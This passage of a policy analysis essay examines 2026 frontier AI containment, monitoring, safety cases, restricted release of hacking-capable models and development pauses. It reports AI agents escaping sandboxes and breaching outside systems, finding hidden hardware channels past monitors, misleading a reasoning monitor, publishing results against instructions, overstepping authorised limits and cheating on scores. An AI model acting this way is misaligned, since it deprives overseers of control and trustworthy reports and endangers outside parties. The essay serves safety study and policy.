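The larger burden at Anthropic was staff time. The company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. It began this effort in April, when it judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside partners. After the July incidents, it also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, higher-risk training environments.

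Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems that ranged from broken tasks to rewards that a model could earn by cheating. This was quality control more than isolation, but repairing such environments also makes a model less likely to try to escape its confinement. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat, the model was willing to break out of a simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies.

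Complete disconnection is more burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would mean moving research teams into them, whether in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety gain would justify the burden for a company acting alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). An anonymous OpenAI security engineer also said in September that training draws on many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments.

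A month later OpenAI announced that it was training its frontier models without live internet access. It had built an offline collection of saved web pages where the models can practise searching and browsing without touching a real site. ETV Bharat reports that the company thinks training and most testing do not need the internet. If so, the usefulness dilemma is milder during training than afterwards, because a developer training a model wants to improve it, and can do so without letting it do any work in the outside world.

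### Sandboxing as one layer

Some of the evidence favours sandboxes. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach unauthorised outside resources. That is a decent record for routine use, but most of those models were probably not trying very hard to get out.

After July, OpenAI cut most connections between its training systems and the internet, keeping a few for purposes such as logging and authentication. It then had teams of its strongest models look for weaknesses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found vulnerabilities in almost all the remaining connected services. The models found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors, but they did discover ways for agents to communicate through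 the hardware itself, the sort of unintended channel that Lampson doubted anyone could list completely. OpenAI has strengthened its defences in response. It designed, ran and reported these tests itself, and they can't show how the repaired system would fare against a stronger model.

Isolation has been most useful when it gave someone time to act. OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result slightly overstates the monitors' performance because OpenAI built them knowing what had happened, but in the real September case the alert came even faster. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and its staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm before they must pause the work.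 Pausing within an hour would have left plenty of time in July, but it would be too slow for a model that could do its damage in ten minutes.

Anthropic also tested several new monitors on its own incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but one that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning misled the monitor about whether the environment was real. A monitor that relies on a model's own account of events can fail for the same reason as the model.

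OpenAI now says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone". In early September, Adler had complained that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing at both companies (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). OpenAI's October changes answer part of that complaint. The 2026 record gives good reason to think that isolation, combined with quick monitoring and a working off switch, can catch an escape before it does much harm, but no reason to think that a sandbox alone will hold a frontier model that is good at hacking and has a motive to leave.

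Someone still has to decide whether the layers together are strong enough. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI treats the idea as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that a safety case for AI can yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power.

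Under the proposed procedure, the team has to make its case on alignment, containment and monitoring, and a colleague who is not one of its authors writes a dissent that the team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one can veto the training run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The veto rule seems strong, but everyone who holds a veto works for the company that wants to train the model.

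The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By October OpenAI was also using safety cases to decide whether evaluations, where the July intrusion began, could proceed. Confining a deployed model is harder because employees can give it wider access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. OpenAI says it then relies more on alignment, monitoring and controls built into the surrounding system. Most of the sandbox is gone by then, so the developer's choice of who may use the model matters much more.

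## Staged and restricted release

Large programs contain flaws that nobody has found. A model that is good at finding them is as useful to a criminal breaking into the software as to the company repairing it, so it matters who gets the model first. Under a staged release, the developer gives the model to defenders and withholds it from everyone else while the defenders repair their software. The argument for this has three premises: defenders repair more flaws with the model than without it, attackers have nothing as good in the meantime, and enough of the repairs reach users before attackers catch up.

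OpenAI set the precedent in 2019 by releasing its language model GPT-2 in steps. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calls this the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument.

Defenders need a head start because they have more to do. An attacker has to find a flaw and work out how to exploit it. The software's maker has to find the flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, release it, and wait for customers to install it. By custom, an outside researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker and waits about 90 days before publishing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this custom protects people less and less, because attackers with good models can find the same flaw themselves. It proposes that AI developers restore the defenders' lead by giving defenders early access to new models.

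### Mythos Preview and the two Astras

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was far better at finding and exploiting software flaws than earlier ones. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, it solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year before. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, for defensive work on their own and open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. IBM joined in May, and about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries followed on 2 June (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*).

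Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws. Landolt and colleagues say this was roughly ten times the number it had found with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

OpenAI restricted a capability instead of a whole model. On 1 September it declared GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Ordinary customers get most of the benefit sooner than they did under Glasswing, but the protection depends on the refusals holding up against millions of users.

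OpenAI also planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Choosing customers carefully would not have solved this problem, since a model can overstep its limits while working for a trustworthy customer.

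### What Glasswing's partners did with their head start

Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded throughout. The data are public records of software flaws from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. Mosk measured the proportional change in monthly disclosures at the Glasswing firms and subtracted the change at the Chinese firms, to cancel out anything that affected both groups equally.

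By this measure, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 percent, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month, from an average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that allow more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150 percent. The same method found no effect when Mosk pretended that the launch had taken place a year earlier. Leaving out any one firm did not change the result much.

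The evidence suggests that the firms were publishing new discoveries rather than old reports they had held back. The median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32. The extra work does not seem to have slowed repairs. Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent for a set of flaws that outsiders had reported to software makers.

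Some of the benefit may have reached other companies. Independent researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws, had no access to Mythos Preview. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese companies. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch, but the researchers did not leave the market.

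The evidence about attacks is weaker. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, this share fell by about 0.9 percentage points, or two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. But Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws relative to other large companies outside China.

These results are compatible because the share of flaws exploited can fall without anyone preventing an attack. For example, if the number of flaws that firms disclose rises from 1,000 to 2,200 and attackers exploit 14 in both cases, the share drops from 1.4 percent to 0.6 percent. Mosk attributes the lower share to such dilution and calls the decline suggestive.

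Publishing a flaw tells attackers where to look, so it is still good news that the number of exploited flaws did not rise. The additional disclosures do not seem to have given attackers many new targets, at least in the first months. But exploited flaws are so rare that Mosk could only rule out large changes, such as a doubling. A reduction in attacks might also take longer to appear, since attackers had probably prepared many of the year's attacks before April.

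### Are Chinese and Russian firms a fair comparison?

Chinese firms make a good comparison group, with the big advantage that none of them could join Glasswing at any point. They also make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems. But they differ from the Glasswing firms in size, the laws they work under and the AI models they can use.

Even the 27 largest or best-known Chinese firms in the study disclosed only about five flaws a month each, compared with 29 for a Glasswing firm. Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. The law would not bias the result if its effect stayed constant, so Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened its rules around the launch and found none in the public data. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after April, and more independent researchers received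 credit for finding flaws in Chinese products. But public data would not include flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

Russian firms hardly matter to the result. Only nine of them appear in the analysis, with ten flaws between them during the year.

| Comparison group | Period | Estimated rise in Glasswing firms' disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120 percent |
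| 27 named Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 90 percent |
| Chinese firms and nine Russian firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120 percent |
| 26 large firms outside China | October 2025 to May 2026 | About 40 percent (weakly significant) |

The last row is the most troubling because large Western companies such as Oracle and Intel are more like the Glasswing firms and, unlike Chinese firms, could buy the best publicly available American models. The smaller estimate may therefore be closer to what Mythos Preview adds for a company that already has good AI tools, while the larger one also includes some of the value of those tools.

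But the comparison with Western firms ends in May, before Glasswing expanded, so it covers only the first two months. Even relative to the Chinese firms, the effect was smaller in those months than later, at about 27 and then 68 percent above the February gap. Some of the 26 firms may also have been among the unnamed organisations that got access in April, which would make the measured difference too small. It seems safe to say that early access led firms to disclose substantially more flaws, but the evidence that Mythos Preview alone doubled the number is much weaker.

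### How long the head start lasts

A head start ends when attackers get an equally capable model. They might steal or build one, but most would probably wait for an open-weight equivalent. Mosk cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that two leading Chinese open-weight models perform about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

Results for a newer model, Kimi K3, roughly agree with this. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced the model in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps in what appears to be the same simulation. That suggests a lag of about five months.

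The lag was longer for some skills. In another test, models had to exploit flaws in a component that web browsers use to run code. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. Comparisons between models can understate what attackers can do. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that hacking ability belongs to the whole system, including the software around the model, so attackers with a weaker model may partly catch up by building better tools for it.

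By a rough calculation, a lead of four to seven months might be long enough to repair about 19 to 33 percent of the serious flaws that Glasswing's partners found. Anthropic reported that the partners found more than 10,000 within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms. If each disclosure comes with a repair, the firms would repair 4 × 470 = 1,880 flaws before an open-weight equivalent appeared four months after the launch, or 3,290 if it took seven months.

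Some of these repairs will not protect everyone yet, because customers take time to install them. Landolt and colleagues use an industry average of 63 days and assume that installation proceeds at a steady pace. The firms would ship about 970 repairs in the last 63 days of the head start, and on average these would be half installed when it ended, which is equivalent to losing about 490 repairs. The protected share therefore falls to about 14 percent after four months, or 28 percent after seven.

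The true figures could be quite different. The 470 disclosures include minor flaws, so the firms are probably repairing serious ones more slowly than this. But the calculation leaves out the other organisations in Glasswing, and attackers who get an equivalent model won't find all the same flaws immediately. Still, if the backlog is anywhere near this large, the partners' ability to repair flaws limits the value of the head start more than their ability to find them. Paying for more engineers to write and test patches might then do as much good as a longer wait.

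### Choosing the waiting period

Landolt and colleagues model the choice of waiting period as a game. The developer first decides how many weeks defenders will have the new model to themselves. Defenders and attackers then each take one action a week, such as looking for a flaw or writing a patch, and each action succeeds with a probability that depends on which model that side has. A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average, so these probabilities determine the expected length of each side's tasks.

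Landolt and colleagues' estimates imply that, with Claude Opus 4.6 on both sides, an attacker has a working exploit after about 12 weeks on average and a defender ships a patch after about 13. If both sides upgrade to Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks and the defender about 10, so the defender's lag grows from about one week to three. If only the defender upgrades, the patch ships after 10 weeks and the exploit is ready after 12, so the defender usually patches first. These averages exclude exploits built by working backwards from a published patch. Landolt and colleagues conclude that a better model makes defenders safer only if attackers don't have it too.

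They then varied the estimated probabilities at random, 150 times for each of four successive model upgrades. Giving defenders early access was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of these trials, beating release to everyone and release to nobody. Early access did best for the upgrade to Mythos Preview, where the recommended head start was about 24 weeks if defenders had two flaws to deal with and 12 weeks if they had one.

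Landolt and colleagues got their probabilities by giving benchmark results to five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, and asking for estimates. Five personas of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The cost of delay was also an assumption. A more basic limitation is that, in every draw, attackers stay one model behind until the developer gives them the new one. The 80 to 95 percent therefore measures how robust the result is to uncertainty about the models' abilities, but not to theft or a rival release. With open-weight models four to seven months behind, an equivalent could appear well before the 168 days were over.

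Commey includes that possibility. Suppose that defenders put a repair into use at an average rate of μ per year, and that attackers obtain a substitute model at an average rate of λ per year. The developer will release the model to everyone after τ years. If both events are equally likely to happen at any moment, the chance that defenders finish before attackers get a substitute and before the public release is:

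μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders win the race if there is no deadline. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the deadline.

In Commey's main example, μ is 2.5 a year, so a repair takes just under five months on average. If attackers need an average of 5.5 months to get a substitute, the middle of the estimated open-weight lag, λ is about 2.2 a year. Defenders then have a 48 percent chance of success with a six-month head start and 53 percent with a year. An unlimited head start would add less than one percentage point, because attackers will probably have a substitute within the first year. If attackers need only six weeks on average, no head start gives defenders more than a 22 percent chance.

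Commey's formula assumes that a substitute could arrive at any moment, which fits theft better than open-weight releases, since these have followed the frontier at a more regular interval. If an equivalent always took exactly 5.5 months to arrive, defenders would have a 68 percent chance with any head start at least that long. The formula may therefore be somewhat too pessimistic about the present.

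Commey also proves that the best waiting period shrinks to zero as attackers get faster at finding substitutes. The benefit of waiting is at most a constant times μ/(μ + λ), which approaches zero as λ grows. But waiting always deprives other users of the model, and once attackers are fast enough, that loss outweighs the benefit of even a short wait. In the extreme case, where a hostile state already has an equally good model, withholding this one only takes a tool away from defenders.

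Delaying a public release can still be worthwhile if there are many less skilled criminals, but only until a substitute is public. These criminals cannot steal or build a substitute, so a public release may be their only way to get one. Commey counts the harm they do separately.

In a wider comparison, Commey tested four policies on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. A head start for defenders was best in 31 percent of them, and immediately publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 44 percent. This is much less favourable to early access than Landolt and colleagues' result, partly because Commey counts the benefits of open models and lets attackers find substitutes. The percentages depend heavily on which assumptions the analyst allows, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. In both models, a head start is most valuable when defenders work quickly and attackers have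 no good alternative.

### When access depends on nationality

The original Glasswing partners were all based in the United States, and Anthropic's terms exclude companies under Chinese or Russian control. Mosk compares this to an export control, but one set by a private company. Mosk's results suggest that software from the favoured countries may become safer than software from elsewhere.

Many of the excluded firms sell their products abroad, so flaws in those products also affect people outside China. Attackers who exploit flaws in Chinese products mostly target routers and cameras, which they combine into large networks of infected devices. If a router maker cannot use the best model to repair its products, attackers can use those routers against anyone. The policy therefore leaves some flaws unfixed that everyone would benefit from fixing, though Anthropic has an understandable reason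 to withhold a powerful hacking tool from companies that a rival government might control.

Allied countries can lose access too. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate these users from the rest, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

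Anthropic believed the government had acted on a report that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards. It replied that the software flaws in question were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a bypass. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after its researchers had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Riegler and colleagues note that the government attached conditions, including a duty to report malicious activity, and that nobody had an agreed way to measure how much the bypass added to what people could already do. If Anthropic was right that it added little, the suspension gave almost no protection and deprived defenders of the models for about three weeks.

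Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that other countries negotiate guaranteed access, run models on computers they control, and keep open-weight models available as a fallback. Building their own frontier model would be too expensive for nearly all of them. Losing access is mostly a future danger, since most successful intrusions still result from basic security failings, which countries can fix without a frontier model. The danger will grow if defenders come to depend on models that another government can switch off.

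### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also keep a model for its own staff indefinitely. This shields the public from misuse, but the company's own use of the model can still go wrong.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose work reached the public although the model itself was never released to the public. OpenAI had built this general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The company allowed limited internal use and monitored it, but the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. It once left its sandbox and posted research results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but several people had already seen the idea and used it in their own work.

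OpenAI paused access and rebuilt its safeguards. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that looks at whole sequences of actions and can stop the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

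OpenAI presents this as a success for gradual deployment, and to some extent it was, because the company found the problems while few people were using the model and was able to stop. But unreleased research models also took part in the Hugging Face intrusion and in one of Anthropic's test incidents. Limiting a model's users did not prevent any of these failures, because users did not cause them. Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar point about regulation, which they think concentrates on the terms of public release and pays too little attention to how companies deploy and contain their models.

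Keeping a model internal also concentrates power. A company that uses a model to help build the next one can extend its lead over everyone limited to older models. Commey calls this kind of gap a "capability moat" and lists political capture among the possible downsides of controlled access. If the company's leaders misjudge the model or use it for their own ends, outsiders have little chance to notice. A public release at least lets independent researchers test the company's claims about its model.

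Developers could give inspectors access to a model without offering it to customers. This would keep most of the protection against misuse and let someone outside the company look for signs of lost control. But inspectors would need to see how employees use the model, since OpenAI's own tests had missed the problems that appeared in use. Inspection also would not share the model's benefits. In the game that Landolt and colleagues analyse, withholding a model from everyone leaves both defenders and attackers with the previous one, so defenders never get the head start that made restricted release attractive.

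## Delay and what the time would buy

A company that withholds a finished model can still keep building the next one. Delay slows that work too, to give safety research time to catch up. Delay takes four main forms.

In a unilateral pause, one developer stops some of its work without waiting for others. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, distinguishes two versions. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead", which means using its advantage to work on safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and let others pass. In a coordinated pause, several developers stop together, either by agreement or because a government requires it. In a slowdown, developers continue at a lower pace. Under a waiting period, a developer may finish a new model but may not use it to help build more capable ones until a fixed time has passed.

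AI companies now prefer to talk about "pacing", which usually means a slowdown or a waiting period. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

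### The 2023 pause debate

In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months. When Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing later that year, the organisers could not find anyone to defend a six-month pause. *Pause For Thought* explains that the letter was a compromise between people who wanted different things. Most participants also thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run, so a six-month pause might not delay anything.

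Supporters of a surgical pause wanted to stop just before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers learn more from advanced models. The pause should also be slightly shorter than the lead over less careful rivals, so a country that is two years ahead could stop for almost two years. But nobody knows exactly when AI will become dangerous or how long the lead is.

David Manheim preferred a pause that would last until governments had set up an agency to monitor frontier models. Nora Belrose opposed any pause. She expected one to push research into illegal laboratories and less careful countries, and to start bitter disputes about when to lift it.

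Manheim concluded that most of these disagreements were about predictions rather than values. People who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, while most pessimists seemed open to evidence that particular systems were safe. The case for delay relies on five such predictions:

1. Safety work lags behind capability.
2. More time would narrow the gap.
3. Researchers can do the necessary work without stronger models.
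4. Developers will use the time for that work.
5. The delay will not hand the lead to someone worse.

### How far behind safety research is

Karnofsky (2024) wrote in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that AI risk management was still in its infancy and that research could easily take decades to bring it to maturity. Since then, AI capabilities have advanced faster. The Associated Press reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year.

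There is also reason to expect the gap to widen. A developer can quickly find out whether a model has become better at programming, because a program either works or doesn't. Some alignment failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably, so they get fewer chances to learn from their mistakes.

Belrose thought that alignment was going fairly well because developers had succeeded in making language models behave. Other participants replied that such training might produce models that behave well only towards people with power over them. The 2026 incidents partly support the critics, since Anthropic's pre-release audits missed misalignment that later appeared in tests. The incidents do not show that any model was deceiving its developers in a sustained way.

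Amodei claimed in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could considerably reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. A commenter on *The Checklist*, a 2024 plan for AI safety work, wanted perhaps five years or more between AI that transforms the economy and AI that is wildly superhuman.

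The time safety researchers need to catch up depends heavily on how much capability advances during the delay. Suppose they are three years behind and do a year's worth of work each year, while capability advancing at its usual speed creates a year's worth of new safety work each year. If capability stands still, they catch up in three years. If it advances at half speed, they gain only half a year annually and need six years. At nine tenths of the usual speed, they need thirty. A mild slowdown therefore does little for researchers who are far behind, unless they can also work faster.

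Karnofsky was not writing about pauses, but his argument gives a reason to doubt that time alone is enough. He wanted companies to adopt imperfect safety rules early and revise them as they noticed problems, because he thought research isolated from practice would be too slow. A pause that stopped companies from trying out their rules could therefore waste much of the time it gained. But a pause in training would leave existing models in use, so companies could keep trying out their rules on those and would lose only the chance to learn from stronger models.

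### Does safety research need the newest models?

Losing that chance could matter a great deal. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described Anthropic's belief that leading on safety required building advanced models. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *The Checklist* that the company's ability to do safety work depended "in large part on our access to frontier technology". There are good reasons for this belief, though it is also convenient for a company that sells frontier models. Researchers can't study how a model behaves on a week-long task until a model can work for a week. Belrose added that theorists who wrote before there were interesting AI systems had led the field into dead ends.

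*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that tested how much alignment work existing models can do. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, by then no longer Anthropic's strongest model, to run automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for ways to train undesirable behaviour out of another model. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

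For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, and submitted the code to a monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

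The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If training raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40 percent to 70 percent, the method closed half the gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which makes the overall score zero if any test shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

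According to Anthropic's summary, the agents found methods that worked for all ten failures and closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. The leading methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and the ones chosen for further study worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap across several runs, while six human researchers closed an average of 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents because the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing the results, while each run's figure was the best of about 150 attempts. According to Anthropic, the agents beat the best human proposal for deception by only 20 percent.

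Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 without most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit. Anthropic's full training closed 72 percent in the released Opus 4.8.

Researchers already knew how to measure all of these failures. When the agents trained against just one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so the results depend on having several good tests, which researchers would not have for an unknown failure. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance, though none of these attempts became a reported result. The first version of the study had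 a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

Researchers can therefore do a lot of useful work on known failures without stronger models. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether today's models could align a far more capable one, because Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are almost equally capable. They score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

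The results also favour pausing late. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers without these agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them. Chen and colleagues spent about $4 an hour to run their agents, excluding the training chips, and paid people $150 an hour. A month of delay can therefore produce much more research now than it could in 2023, provided that the pause lets existing models keep running.

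### What companies did with their pauses

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed failures. Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that OpenAI committed in August to stop some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. The September breach led to a further 11-day stop. OpenAI used both pauses largely to repair its isolation and monitoring, and Anthropic used its summer pause for the same purpose. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its higher-risk training but kept some of the riskiest environments closed until someone had reviewed them or updated their monitors.

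These pauses are weak evidence that companies would use a longer delay well. The companies had an obvious defect to fix and could resume once they had fixed it, whereas nobody yet knows what would count as finishing the work on alignment.

Anthropic's latest postponement is a better test, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that this let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also put off full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

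The number of issues does not show how serious they were. Fixing them also does more to prevent model theft than to align a model, although Amodei gives alignment as one reason for the delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. It points out that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the company probably did postpone something. But Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and it alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue.

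Independent evaluators could help with this. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and it has promised such evaluators roughly the same access its employees have. Mowshowitz finds that companies have not fully kept this promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Even with full access, an evaluator would find it easier to confirm that staff had moved to safety work than to confirm that the work was succeeding.

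People also disagree about how to use the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to use a pause to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that even today's best researchers can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects that approach to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to the brain. He would rather focus on making automated alignment researchers safe and effective.

### The 14-day wait and the 60-to-90-day proposal

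On 30 November Amodei also proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Companies already use AI for parts of this work. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Developers would be legally required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

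Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay for itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the delay as an experiment that applies to each model that "advances the frontier".

Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt from the delay, so safety researchers can use the newest model before their colleagues in capability research. This partly answers the objection that delay deprives safety researchers of the models they need. However, the company decides which work counts as safety work, and some work, such as improving the software that runs experiments, could help both kinds of research.

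A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose each new model lets them work 1.5 times as fast as the last one. In a 75-day wait, they do work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so they lose 25 days. If they need four such models to reach some milestone, they reach it 100 days late. If a new model would have tripled their speed, they would lose 50 days in the same wait, so the restriction has more effect when self-improvement is faster.

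*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much these measures would achieve. The estimates are medians of very wide ranges. The one for the longer wait is based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
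| 14-day wait for each new model | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | AI fully automates AI research about 2 months later, and nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later |

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", but by the model's estimate it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Both could be right. Amodei compares the delay with the few months that separate American companies, and six weeks is a large part of that lead. The model's estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even several times that would be a short delay.

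Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Nobody has good evidence about how long alignment will take, so neither Amodei's estimate nor Lifland's deserves much confidence. But if Lifland is even roughly right, a 90-day wait is far too short to be the main safeguard.

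They also differ on other legislation. Amodei wants to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but expects disputes over whether particular models are safe enough. He sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development.

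### How long a lead can last

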